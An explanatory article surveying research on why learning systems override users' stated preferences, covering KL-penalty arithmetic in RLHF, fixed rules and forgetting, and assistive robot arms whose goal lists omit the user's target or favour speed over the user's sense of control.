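*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that produces the tie at 0.34. Two replies become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. Here that value is 1 / log 19.

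Under the standard way of fitting a reward model, a 1-point gap in reward means that raters would choose the short reply in 73% of comparisons. The trained model matches that figure only if β is about 0.25. At β = 1, the reference model's preference for long replies keeps the share of short ones far below 73%, and at β = 0.1, long replies almost vanish, although raters would choose them in 27% of comparisons. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this distortion remains even if the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly. They also looked at pairs of replies from two small models of the time and found that the reference model's preference between the two replies was often close to 0% or 100%. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability shrinks with every word. Ratios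 far more lopsided than 95:5 may therefore be common between whole replies.

However, many developers now set β very low. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and at that setting a reward gap of just 0.003 would cancel a 95:5 habit. Reference habits would then survive mainly when replies tie in reward, which keeps the ratio at 95:5 whatever β is, or when the reference model practically never gives a reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the model settles on the highest-scoring reply among those the reference model supports, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero, like Portuguese in the film service. This describes the ideal end point, which real training methods only approximate, as Fan points out.

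Developers can also loosen the penalty by resetting the reference model to the newly trained one and training again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, *k* rounds of this have the same effect as dividing β by *k*. Five rounds at β = 1 would therefore raise the share of short replies from 5% to 89%. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar reward-model scores, but repeated resets did significantly better than a low β on the true reward, which the reward model was meant to estimate.

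None of this arithmetic includes the individual user's preferences. The reward usually reflects raters in general, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the raters may not represent the wider population. They cite projects that recruited raters only in the United States, or only in the United States and Southeast Asia, and two projects in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. Suppose raters on the whole prefer long replies by half a point. Short replies then fall to 3% at β = 1 and to 0.4% at β = 0.2, so a weaker penalty moves the assistant further from what a user who prefers short replies wants.

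That user can ask for short replies. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt that includes "keep it brief" has its own reference probabilities and rewards. If the reference model already follows such requests well, the penalty helps preserve that behavior, but it works against the user if the reference model tends to ignore them.

### Fixed priority and lost evidence

A fixed rule multiplies the probability of every forbidden outcome by 0 and of every permitted outcome by 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues use this form for a chat system that must never curse. Based on a user's request, for example, the system might word a message with a swear word 60% of the time, mildly 30% and formally 10%. The rule changes these probabilities to 0%, 75% and 25%. If the user insists on the swear word, and the probabilities before the rule become 99%, 0.75%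 and 0.25%, the rule still produces 0%, 75% and 25%.

Under a fixed rule, the user's preference only affects the choice among permitted outcomes, however strong it is. A heavy penalty in a weighted sum differs because a strong enough preference can outweigh it.

A prior can also outweigh evidence because the system discards the evidence. Suppose the music app with a prior worth 100 observations deletes what it has learned at the end of each session. If the listener makes 20 choices per session, the app's estimate of the chance of A falls from 80% to 68% during each session, then resets to 80%. After 50 sessions and 1,000 choices, the estimate has never gone below 68%, while an app that had kept every choice would put it at 16%.

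Partial forgetting has a similar effect. If the app discards half of its stored observations after each session, the number it holds at the end of a session levels off at 40, and the estimate never drops below 60%. The app would need to hold 75 of this listener's choices at once to bring the estimate down to 50%. Some systems forget on purpose, because tastes change or because the law or the user requires deletion. Feeds that return to their old behaviour after a user has changed them may be doing something similar.

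### What more data can cure, and how to tell the causes apart

More data about the user reliably fixes the problem only when the cause is a strong prior, and even then slowly. Fixing the other causes requires changing the list, the weights, the training, the rule or the memory.

| Cause | Effect of more evidence about this user | Sign that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Gradual improvement | The estimate moves a little with each observation |
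| Missing possibility | None, or growing confidence in a wrong option | Every option on the list predicts the user's behaviour badly |
| Weighted sum | Improvement only if the evidence adds to the term that is losing | The system's estimate of the preference is right, but the outcome contradicts it |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | Little, unless the evidence enters the prompt or the reward | The reward model favours one style, but the trained model mostly produces another |
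| Fixed rule | None | The outcome never occurs, although similar ones outside the rule do |
| Lost evidence | Improvement until the session ends | Behaviour is right late in one session and wrong early in the next |

An outsider can investigate how a system handles a user's feedback by sending the same clear signal repeatedly, recording each response, and then starting a new session. A steady drift towards the user's choice suggests a strong prior, while a sudden switch after several button presses suggests a penalty that adds up. If the responses return to their starting point in the new session, this suggests that the system deleted the earlier evidence.

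A flat line is harder to interpret because a short test can't distinguish a very strong prior from a fixed rule. If the music app's prior were worth 10,000 observations, for example, the estimate after 20 choices would be 79.9%. The developer could tell the two apart by changing one element and repeating the test with the same evidence, which the third condition for an override also requires.

A missing possibility has a more distinctive sign that a system can check for, which is that the user's behaviour is unlikely under every explanation on its list. In the film service, three Portuguese films in a row had a chance of about one in 8,000 under even the best listed explanation. Fu and colleagues built a similar check into their robot, which compares the direction of the user's joystick commands with the movement that each listed goal would call for. If the user is steering more than 90 degrees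 away from all of these movements, the robot stops assisting and returns full control to the user. They recognise that the cause may be either a missing goal or a poor plan for reaching a listed one.

To check the effect of the reference-model penalty, the developer can compare the odds of two styles before and after training. According to GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of the odds should have shifted by the reward gap divided by β. If it has, and short replies are still rare despite earning a higher reward, the penalty is keeping them rare. If the reward gap is near zero or favours long replies, a weaker penalty won't help, and the developer needs different ratings or a way to include the user's own.

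All these tests depend on the system learning from evidence, which some language models hardly do. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) introduced a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred, over five rounds. An ideal assistant would use Bayes' rule to work out how much the user cares about price, departure time, duration and stops. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without specific training, language models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that does this looks from the outside as if it has a very strong prior.

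*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of one small model on the same task. The version without special training agreed with the ideal assistant about a third of the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing. A version trained on users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its early wrong guesses, agreed 84%.

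The researchers also used each version's internal activity to decode what it had inferred about the user. The version trained on true choices held more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations used. When the researchers explicitly calculated the best flight from its decoded beliefs, the results were better than the model's own choices. A wrong recommendation therefore doesn't prove that a system has failed to learn what the user wants. Here, part of the fault was in how the model turned beliefs into choices, and a sixth or seventh round of evidence might have done little to fix that.

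## Assistive robots that leave out the user's goal

If a robot arm's list of possible targets omits the object its user is reaching for, the arm moves away from that object and the user has to push against it. The same kind of gap in a film service, such as a list with no Portuguese, only leads it to recommend the wrong films. Researchers can measure the effect on the robot's user by deliberately leaving a target off the list and timing what happens.

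### How the robot guesses the goal

Suppose Amira, who has limited use of her hands, steers a robot arm with a joystick at breakfast. The robot's goal set contains a mug and a spoon. Many times a second, the robot picks the goal that best fits her steering so far and blends its own movement towards that goal with her command. The robot's share of the blend is α.

Dragan and Srinivasa introduced this scheme as *policy blending* in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) and developed it further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). A policy is a rule for choosing the next movement. Many earlier kinds of assistance turned out to be policy blending with different rules for α. In some, the robot took over completely near an object, while in others its share of control grew with its confidence, up to a maximum.

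In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) pick the most likely goal by measuring how much of a detour the user's route would be on the way to each one. The detour is the length of the route so far, plus the best route from there to the goal, minus the best route from the start. The larger the detour, the less likely the goal. Suppose each extra centimetre multiplies a goal's score by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, and Amira's route is a 1 cm detour for the spoon and a 12 cm detour for the mug. The scores are 0.61 and 0.0025. Scaled to add up to 1, they give the spoon a probability of 99.6%.

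Now suppose she wants a napkin, which isn't on the list. Her route would be a 12 cm detour if she were heading for the mug and a 26 cm detour if she were heading for the spoon, so both scores are tiny (0.0025 and 0.000002). But scaling the scores to sum to 1 gives the mug a probability of 99.9%. The estimate is wrong but more certain than before, because the robot compares the listed goals only with each other. The napkin started with a probability of zero, so it stays at zero however she moves.

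The harm depends on α, the robot's share of control. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, eight students moved their arms to guide a robot called HERB to the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the robot's movement also led there. In the other half, it led to whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those with the wrong movement took 30 seconds longer than those with the right one. When the robot was wrong, a timid setting, which limited its share, was faster than an aggressive one. On hard tasks where the robot was right, every student was faster with the aggressive setting. Some students said they no longer trusted that setting once they had seen the robot go wrong.

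### A grasping task with the target missing

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, had 18 people do three tasks with a robot arm. They did each task manually with a game controller, with an assistant whose set of goals the researchers fixed beforehand, and with an assistant that built its own set of goals from a camera on the arm. Participants didn't know which version they were using, and the order was random.

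In the first task, people moved two objects onto pedestals, and the fixed list gave the exact position of both. Both assistants needed significantly less joystick input than manual control. The camera-based assistant was also significantly faster than manual control and, according to the analysis, its time was within about 8 seconds of the fixed-list assistant's. Slightly more people preferred the fixed-list assistant than either alternative.

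In the second task, people shelved bottled drinks while someone else put more on the table and moved them around, so the fixed list went out of date. The outdated list did surprisingly little harm. Both assistants were still significantly faster than manual control, and neither was significantly better than the other.

The third task was to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. The researchers made the task easy to do by hand but left the target off the fixed list, which held only the two front objects. With that list, people took significantly longer and pushed the joystick significantly more than with the camera-based assistant, and they did significantly worse than with no assistance. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 differed just as sharply.

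| Average rating | Manual control | Fixed list without the target | Camera-built list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Speed | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Trust | 4.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Feeling of control | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Interest in working with the robot again | 5.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

Nobody preferred the fixed-list assistant for this task. A majority chose the camera-based one and 38% chose manual control. One participant thought the task was impossible with the fixed list and said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" The arm kept switching between the two listed objects while the participant tried to steer it to the third.

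This is a very clear case of an override because the two assistants differed only in where their lists came from. They used the same method of estimating the goal, the same rule for α and the same speed. When the target was on the list, the same sort of steering got people the object they wanted. The study may understate the problem for a new user at home, because its practice session included a deliberately faulty list to teach participants to correct the robot.

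The camera-based assistant's goal set can also be incomplete. The assistant relied on image-recognition software to count the objects correctly, and Belsare and colleagues report that lighting could affect the count. They also gave both assistants the places where objects could go, so the camera only had to find things to pick up.

### How closeness outweighs a push

Both assistants scored every listed object with the same formula:

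Confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

At full push, agreement is 1 if the user steers straight at the object, 0 if they steer at right angles to it, and −1 if they steer directly away. Belsare and colleagues chose the two weights after a small pilot study. If distance is in metres, the formula gives these values:

| User's push | Object 10 cm away | Object 50 cm away |
|---|---|---|
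| Straight towards it | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| At right angles, or no push | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Directly away from it | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Pushing the joystick directly away from an object at 10 cm subtracts 0.3 from that object's confidence score, but being close to it adds 0.63. Confidence stays above zero for any object within about 85 cm, whatever the user does with the joystick. In the grasping task, the target had no score, and the gripper had to pass close to both listed objects to reach it, so one of them always scored well.

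The formula also uses only the gripper's current position and the user's current push, so ten seconds of steady steering count for no more than an instant. A system that added up the evidence over time would at least have had a long record of pushes that fitted neither object.

The robot's share of the command, α, rises with its highest confidence in any goal, up to a limit of 0.8. Suppose α is at the limit and the user pushes the joystick as far as it goes in exactly the opposite direction to the robot's command, at equal strength. The combined command is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 towards the robot's goal. At the study's arm speed of 5 cm a second, the arm would still move towards the wrong object at 3 cm a second.

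Even so, only one participant failed the grasping task with the fixed list. Belsare and colleagues credit the limit on α, and a simple example shows how the user's one-fifth share of control could be enough. The target was between the listed objects and behind them, so a user heading for it often pushed across the robot's movement rather than directly against it. If the robot's command is to the left and the user pushes forward, the arm still moves forward at 1 cm a second. When the robot then switches to the object on the right, its sideways movements partly cancel out, while the forward movement adds up. Moving forward at a fifth of the normal speed would feel much as the participants described.

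Pushing away from an object also lowers its confidence score, which can bring α below the limit. Once α is under 0.5, the user's push outweighs an equal push from the robot in the opposite direction. If the designers had let α reach 1, the user's push could have affected the movement only by changing which listed object scored highest, and the user wanted neither of them.

### Detecting that no listed goal fits

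The robot in the napkin example could have detected its mistake, since both detours were large. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already described a check of this kind for robots that people correct by pushing the arm. The robot in that paper carries a cup, and its designers let it adjust how high it holds the cup above the table. A woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot can't adjust its distance from people, but her push also lowers the arm slightly. An ordinary learning rule treats this as a request to carry the cup lower, and the robot does so from then on.

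The method asks whether the push was an efficient way to make the change that the robot registered. It calculates the smallest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount, and compares the two:

Score = *k* / (2 × (actual push² − smallest push²))

Here *k* is the number of independent ways the arm can move, which is 7 in the study. If the woman pushed with a strength of 10 when 2 would have lowered the arm just as much, the score is 7 / (2 × 96), or 0.04. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push almost straight down, perhaps with a strength of 3 when 2.8 would have been enough, and the score would be about 3. A low score suggests the person wanted something else.

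To interpret the scores, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability that a new correction concerns something it can adjust. It learns less from the push when that probability is lower, and nothing when it is zero. In a further study with 12 participants, this method significantly reduced errors when people corrected something the robot couldn't adjust, and made no significant difference when they corrected something it could. Participants also reported less unintended learning, measured with survey statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot."

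This prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, so it still holds the cup at the right height. But it doesn't learn to keep the cup farther from the woman, and next time the cup passes too close to her again.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to policy blending. The robot gives each goal a score that falls as the user's detour grows, and the scores are not scaled to add up to 1. The robot's share of control, α, is 1 − 1/score for the most likely goal, or zero if that score is below 1. A score of 5 gives α = 0.8. Amira's route to the napkin would give low scores for both the mug and the spoon, so she would keep full control.

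Eleven people tested the method with a simulated robot arm. When their goal was missing from the robot's list, they pressed fewer keys and stayed closer to the intended path than with a standard version of policy blending. They did about as well as with no assistance, which is the intended result when the robot can't help. Participants then demonstrated each missing task five times so the robot could add it to its list. With the new assistance, pouring from a cup, the harder of the two tasks, took significantly less effort than with manual control. Reaching a new location also took less effort, but the movement was no more accurate.

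Both kinds of check can fail, in opposite directions. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, warn that a robot can mistake a goal missing from its list for a listed goal pursued a little unsteadily. The risk grows as the list gets richer, because some listed goal will nearly always fit a single push fairly well. Only more input from the person can show that no single listed goal explains all of it. Conversely, Zurek and colleagues note that a very unsteady user with a listed goal can seem to be doing something new, and would then lose the robot's help. Someone with a tremor could lose that help when they need it most.

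### Proposing goals during use

Since 2025, researchers have used large pretrained models to replace the designer's list. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to list what a user could plausibly do in the scene in front of the robot. Several copies of the model then predict the user's intention from how the robot has been moving. If enough of the predictions match, the robot says the predicted intention aloud, and the user presses a key to accept or reject it. If the user accepts, the robot carries out that step on its own.

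In a study with 13 people, users completed 88.9% of tasks with CASPER, 76.4% with manual control, and 40.3% with an assistant that chose the object closest to the gripper. A robot that relies on closeness can therefore choose the wrong object even when the right one is among its options. In one test, methods based on closeness chose a box of sweetener as the place to pour pasta because the gripper had moved nearer to it than to the pan.

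A robot that asks first doesn't pull against its user, but a wrong guess still interrupts them. CASPER is also limited to a fixed list of eight skills, such as picking up, pouring and pressing a button. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet represent a user's preference for how the robot moves, such as following a particular path.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, do without an explicit goal set. They use a pretrained robot model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, and blend its output with the user's joystick commands. The range of tasks in its training data works like an unwritten list, since the model often fails when objects or instructions differ from those it was trained on. With no input from the user, α is 1. While the user is steering, the system follows one of three rules. It can drop α to 0, hold it at 0.5, or set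 it by how far the two commands agree:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 × agreement))

This gives 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposite. It has no term for closeness, so a push in the opposite direction returns almost all control to the user.

In tests with a real arm, 13 people succeeded in 64% to 77% of attempts, depending on the rule. The success rate was 34.5% for manual control and 8.3% for the robot model alone. In simulation, the agreement rule reached 75%, but the rule that held α at 0.5 did no better than manual control, with 44% for each. Zhou and colleagues think the equal split added to people's workload because one simulated task required them to steer steadily against the model's movement. With α at 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel out and the arm stops.

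Fu and colleagues (September 2026) keep a set of possible goals but revise it throughout the task. A language model receives a description of the scene and a record of the goals the user has already completed or rejected, and proposes goals such as "open the oven". The system collects many proposals and groups the ones that mean the same thing. It stops collecting when at most 5% of the proposals are goals that have come up only once, for example 2 out of 40, and drops those goals. Each remaining goal's prior probability is its share of the proposals. Because the prior depends on what the language model tends to propose, an unusual wish, such as putting a sponge in the microwave, may never make the list.

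The rest of the design reduces the harm from such a gap. The robot's share of control, α, never rises above 0.1, so when the user and the robot push equally hard in opposite directions, the net result is 0.8 in the user's direction. At the limit that Belsare and colleagues set, it would be 0.6 in the robot's direction. When the robot returns full control because the user's steering fits none of the goals, the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. A user with an unusual goal goes without help for a while but doesn't have to fight the arm.

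Twelve people compared this system with manual control, SAPS and CASPER. On familiar tasks, the new system succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS or CASPER. On new tasks, it reached 100% success by the third attempt, while SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. That comparison is uneven because participants repeated the new tasks only with the new system, and they had to steer through the entire first attempt while it recorded what they did. Success rates and total times were similar to those for manual control, but people spent less time steering.

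Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the new system, and the other preferred manual control. Eight ranked SAPS last. They complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs", even though they had told it their goal aloud, which they didn't do with the new system. They said CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", and they had to keep rejecting its guesses until it found the right one.

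These complaints contrast with the earlier SAPS study, in which none of the 13 people who used the real arm ranked manual control first. This may be because manual control was harder in that study. People watched the arm through a webcam and failed at most of their manual attempts, so even imperfect help was valuable. In the study by Fu and colleagues, participants sat beside the table and could do the tasks well manually, so any resistance from the robot only got in their way. Each team also chose its own tasks and found that its own system did best on them.

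### Who took part

None of these studies had more than 18 participants, and most recruited students or other people around a university. The average age was 25 in Belsare et al., 22 in Fu et al. and 29 in Liu et al. Two of the papers state that the participants in their main studies were non-disabled, and the others don't mention disabled participants. The only disabled participant reported is a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who tested SAPS at home using large joysticks and the movement left in his shoulders. He was already an expert at controlling robots, and he preferred manual control.

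The results could differ in either direction for the people these arms are meant to help. Participants got past a wrong goal by pushing firmly and steadily for as long as it took. Someone with weak or shaky hands may be unable to do that, so a missing goal could stop them altogether. But a robot share of 0.1, which suited students who could do the tasks by hand, may be too little for someone who can barely steer the arm. Raising the share gives that person more help but also makes a wrong guess harder to resist.

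## Assistive robots that favour speed over the user's control

A robot arm can correctly identify the object its user wants and still help in a way she doesn't want. Suppose Amira is using one to reach for her spoon at breakfast, and it has identified the spoon as her goal. She needs 40 seconds to steer the arm there herself, while the robot alone needs 10. A designer whose objective is to save time or effort would set the robot's share of control, α, as high as possible. But Amira might rather steer the arm herself, because she has been practising or simply because she wants control over her own breakfast.

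An assistive robot that favours speed overrides the user's wish for control only if it has evidence of that wish. A user gives it some evidence by asking for less help, turning down the assistance dial or continuing to push against a correct movement, but not by silently pushing the joystick the way the robot is already going. Most experiments on the subject test the broader question of whether designers are right to assume that people want the fastest help available.

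### Sense of agency

A person's *sense of agency* is the feeling that their own actions are causing what happens. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) draws on the comparator model from cognitive science. According to this theory, people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they get, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency.

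The simplest way to measure sense of agency is a questionnaire, with statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw," but this records a person's judgement after the event. To measure the feeling itself, psychologists use an effect called intentional binding. When asked to estimate the delay between pressing a control and seeing something move, people tend to give shorter estimates if they caused the movement. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, note that recent work has questioned how well such indirect measures predict what matters to users.

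Neither method works while the arm is moving, so Collier and colleagues suggest using the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement as a substitute, which a robot can calculate continuously. Suppose Amira pushes forward and the robot commands a move left with equal strength. With α at 0.25, the arm moves 18 degrees away from where she pushed. At 0.5 the angle is 45 degrees, and at 0.75 it is 72. But if she is also pushing left, the angle is zero whatever α is. A robot that takes the route its user would have taken could therefore supply most of the command with little mismatch.

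### A dial for the amount of help

Collier and colleagues had 24 people steer a robot arm to objects on a table. The robot knew which object was the target, so it couldn't fail the way a robot does when it lacks the user's goal. In the first part of the study, the researchers set α without telling participants its value. People could usually tell two values of α apart when they differed by 0.2, but not when they differed by 0.1.

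As α rose, participants' ratings on all four questions about agency fell, and the arm's path got shorter. Across 120 trials, longer paths went with a stronger sense of agency (a correlation of 0.52), presumably because a low α produces both. But on some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person still rated their agency above the neutral point. The statistical tests also suggest that agency changed most in the middle of the range, so the first quarter of assistance may reduce a user's sense of agency very little.

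In the second part, participants could turn a dial before or during a task to set α anywhere from 0 to 1. They picked up a water bottle, which was easy, and a golf ball from a tee, which was harder. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average α was at or near 0.5. In 20% of trials it was around 1, and in about 5% it was exactly 0. In two-thirds of trials the participant didn't touch the dial after the task began, and only 16% of trials included a change large enough to notice.

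The dial started at 0.5 every time, and Collier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result towards an even split. They also suspect that using a dial while steering was too much to think about. The firmer finding is that people who moved the dial well away from its starting point chose nearly full assistance about four times as often as none. Even then they kept some control, since the arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, at a speed they chose.

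Who decides how a robot behaves may affect agency more than whether it acts by itself. Yang and colleagues showed 21 people aged 18 to 34 descriptions of four household robots and asked how much agency they would feel with each. A model fitted to the answers gives these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Imagined robot | Acts by itself? | Who decides how it behaves | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
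| Steered by the user | No | The user | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user's demonstrations | Yes | The user | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Steered remotely by a hired professional | No | The professional | 1.4 |

The answers concern robots that nobody had used, but they suggest that users can keep most of their agency when a robot acts alone, provided they have taught it what to do.

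### Faster help that people did not prefer

Doubts about automation in this field go back at least to *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), a study that trained and tested ten people with spinal cord injuries for one to two hours a week over three weeks. The participants used a wheelchair-mounted arm to pick things up and put them down, either steering it manually or supervising while it did the work. By the end, both modes took about the same time. The automatic mode needed significantly less effort, but satisfaction did not rise to match. According to Collier and colleagues, average satisfaction was higher with manual control.

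The manual users had also become quicker and needed fewer commands. A single session would not have shown that improvement and would have made automation look better by comparison. With only ten people, though, differences in satisfaction could easily come from who happened to use which mode.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of help. With simple blending, the robot waits to help until it is confident about one goal. With the paper's own method, which is faster, the robot starts at once by moving in whatever direction suits the likely goals taken together. If the mug and the spoon are both on the left, for example, it heads left before it knows which one the person wants.

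Ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. The faster method saved time and joystick effort, and participants noticed that it was quicker. They also felt significantly less in control with it, and one wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants leaned towards blending, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the faster method), but with so few people this result was not statistically significant.

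In the recordings, people who preferred blending often pushed against the faster method. In one example, a recalculation showed that the user's pushes would still have opposed the robot at times even if it had known the right object for certain, so the disagreement was about the route. That user still finished sooner with the faster method, so a designer looking only at completion times would have seen no problem.

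Javdani and colleagues then tested a harder task, in which 23 able-bodied people used a joystick to line up a fork above one of three pieces of food. This time participants liked the faster method significantly more than blending. Blending helped too late, because the robot's prediction of the goal was uncertain 69% of the time and the hardest step, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start.

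The same experiment included manual control and full automation. Automation was the fastest of the four methods, but participants felt less in control with each step from manual control to automation. On average they ranked manual control above full automation, though again not significantly. The fully automatic robot also chose the piece of food itself, and one participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Some of the dislike may therefore have been for getting the wrong food rather than for the robot taking over the steering. Another participant, however, said that automation "made me feel inadequate".

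In the feeding task, the robot also clearly overrode users when it had the right goal. The camera system sometimes got a piece of food's position slightly wrong, and users tried to nudge the fork into line. Javdani and colleagues report that their method kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot. The nudges were evidence of what the person wanted, and the researchers suggest that the robot could reduce its help when a user keeps making such corrections, which is a realistic alternative.

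### What disabled users chose

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 participants, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tuned a robot's help themselves by talking to an operator. They first tried manual control and three preset levels of help, then asked for changes such as "more" or "little less". For each request, the operator slightly adjusted three numbers: how confident the robot had to be before it helped, how confident it had to be to give its maximum help, and how much help that maximum was. Tuning took about ten minutes.

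Participants often chose a setting less efficient than the strongest preset, which they had already tried. In 7 of 34 rounds of tuning, their own setting was clearly slower, and in 14 they had to switch the joystick between its functions more often. When they moved on to a second task, the injured participants asked for more help on average and the uninjured asked for less, even though the uninjured then performed worse. A designer who tested only uninjured people could therefore have wrongly concluded that the arm's intended users would want less help on the second task. But the injured group was four men, which is too few to say how general the pattern is.

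*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon et al., 2020) tested a robot that fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, most of whom had spinal injuries high in the neck. In the version with the least autonomy, the user chose how the fork should pick up the food, when it should approach and at what angle it should reach their mouth. Three other versions each automated one of those decisions. The robot carried out the movements in every version, so the study compared ways of sharing decisions between the user and the robot.

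The differences in preference between versions were not statistically significant, and the study does not support the idea that users welcome each added piece of automation. Participants felt that the least autonomous version took more effort than a fully automatic one they had used earlier. Automating a single decision didn't noticeably reduce that effort, but it added a new way for the robot to fail. The researchers staged errors, and ratings tended to drop when they occurred. In return for more automation, participants said they would accept, on average, the robot failing to pick up the food about 30% of the time and making a mistake in bringing it to their mouth about 25% of the time. They did not notice a third staged error, a five-second delay before the robot approached the mouth.

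Individuals wanted different things. One man wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. Another preferred automation until something went wrong, and then wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of the versions, and their ratings followed a similar pattern, also without significant differences.

A later study with more participants found more moderate preferences. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair tried a robotic arm that suggested directions of movement and left the user to carry them out. When asked afterwards how much automation they would like on a scale up to 10, participants most often chose 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. They said they wanted to stay independent of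 technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential. They had all just spent about an hour with a system near the middle of the scale, which may have drawn their answers towards it.

### When people wanted the robot to take over

Other experiments support strong assistance. You and Hauser (2011), in *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input*, asked 22 novices to steer a simulated arm through clutter with a computer mouse. In one version, the user dragged the arm towards a place and motion-planning software found a way there. This version was twice as fast as any other and scored highly for overall satisfaction, although people felt less in control with the versions that avoided obstacles for them. Jain and Argall, in *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*, read the study as showing that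 users prefer full automation for complex motions. That slightly overstates the result, because each participant used only one version and so never chose between them.

Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students compare two settings of the robot HERB, an aggressive one in which the robot took control early and a timid one. When the task was hard and the robot was heading for the right object, all eight preferred the aggressive setting. When it was heading for the wrong object, they clearly preferred the timid one. They disagreed when the task was easy and the robot was heading for the right object. Some then chose the timid setting, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

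### What explains the split

Task difficulty explains much of the variation in whether users prefer to keep control. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that it reconciles You and Hauser's result with Kim's. Automation halved the time in You and Hauser's simulated clutter, which gave people a reason to give up control, but it saved no time in Kim's study. Javdani's two experiments also fit, since participants leaned against the faster method for simple grasping and favoured it for the awkward fork task. On this view, people accept less control when the automation helps them enough.

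Time saved can't be the whole explanation, because people tolerate far fewer errors than it would justify. One of Bhattacharjee's participants, who owned a robot arm without any automation, said it took about 45 minutes to get one piece of fruit to his mouth. The feeding robot averaged a minute and a half. It could therefore fail 29 times out of 30 and still be no slower, yet the group would accept a failure rate of only around 25% to 30%. A fork that misses someone's mouth is unpleasant, and errors also change how people see the robot. In Javdani's feeding study, five of the eight people who had a failure under full automation blamed the algorithm, while only two of the 19 who failed under manual control commented on their own performance.

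How much control users want also depends on the stakes of the task, even when the task is easy. Yang's participants were happy for a robot to water plants or fetch the post by itself. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, most gave the top rank to the robot they could steer themselves and the lowest to the fully autonomous one.

Impairment probably affects users' preferences partly by making tasks harder, since the same grasp is more difficult for someone with little movement in their hands. Gopinath's results are consistent with this, but Bhattacharjee's are less clear. Participants with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings to the versions in general, but the researchers found no significant evidence that severity changed which version people preferred. They suggest that people with milder impairments expected more of the robot.

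There is little evidence on fatigue. Sessions of an hour or so can't show whether an arm that someone enjoys steering in the morning becomes exhausting by evening. Abilities also vary over longer periods. Two respondents to a survey in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) reported limitations that changed from day to day, and Gopinath and colleagues note that a degenerative disease or successful rehabilitation can change how much help a person needs.

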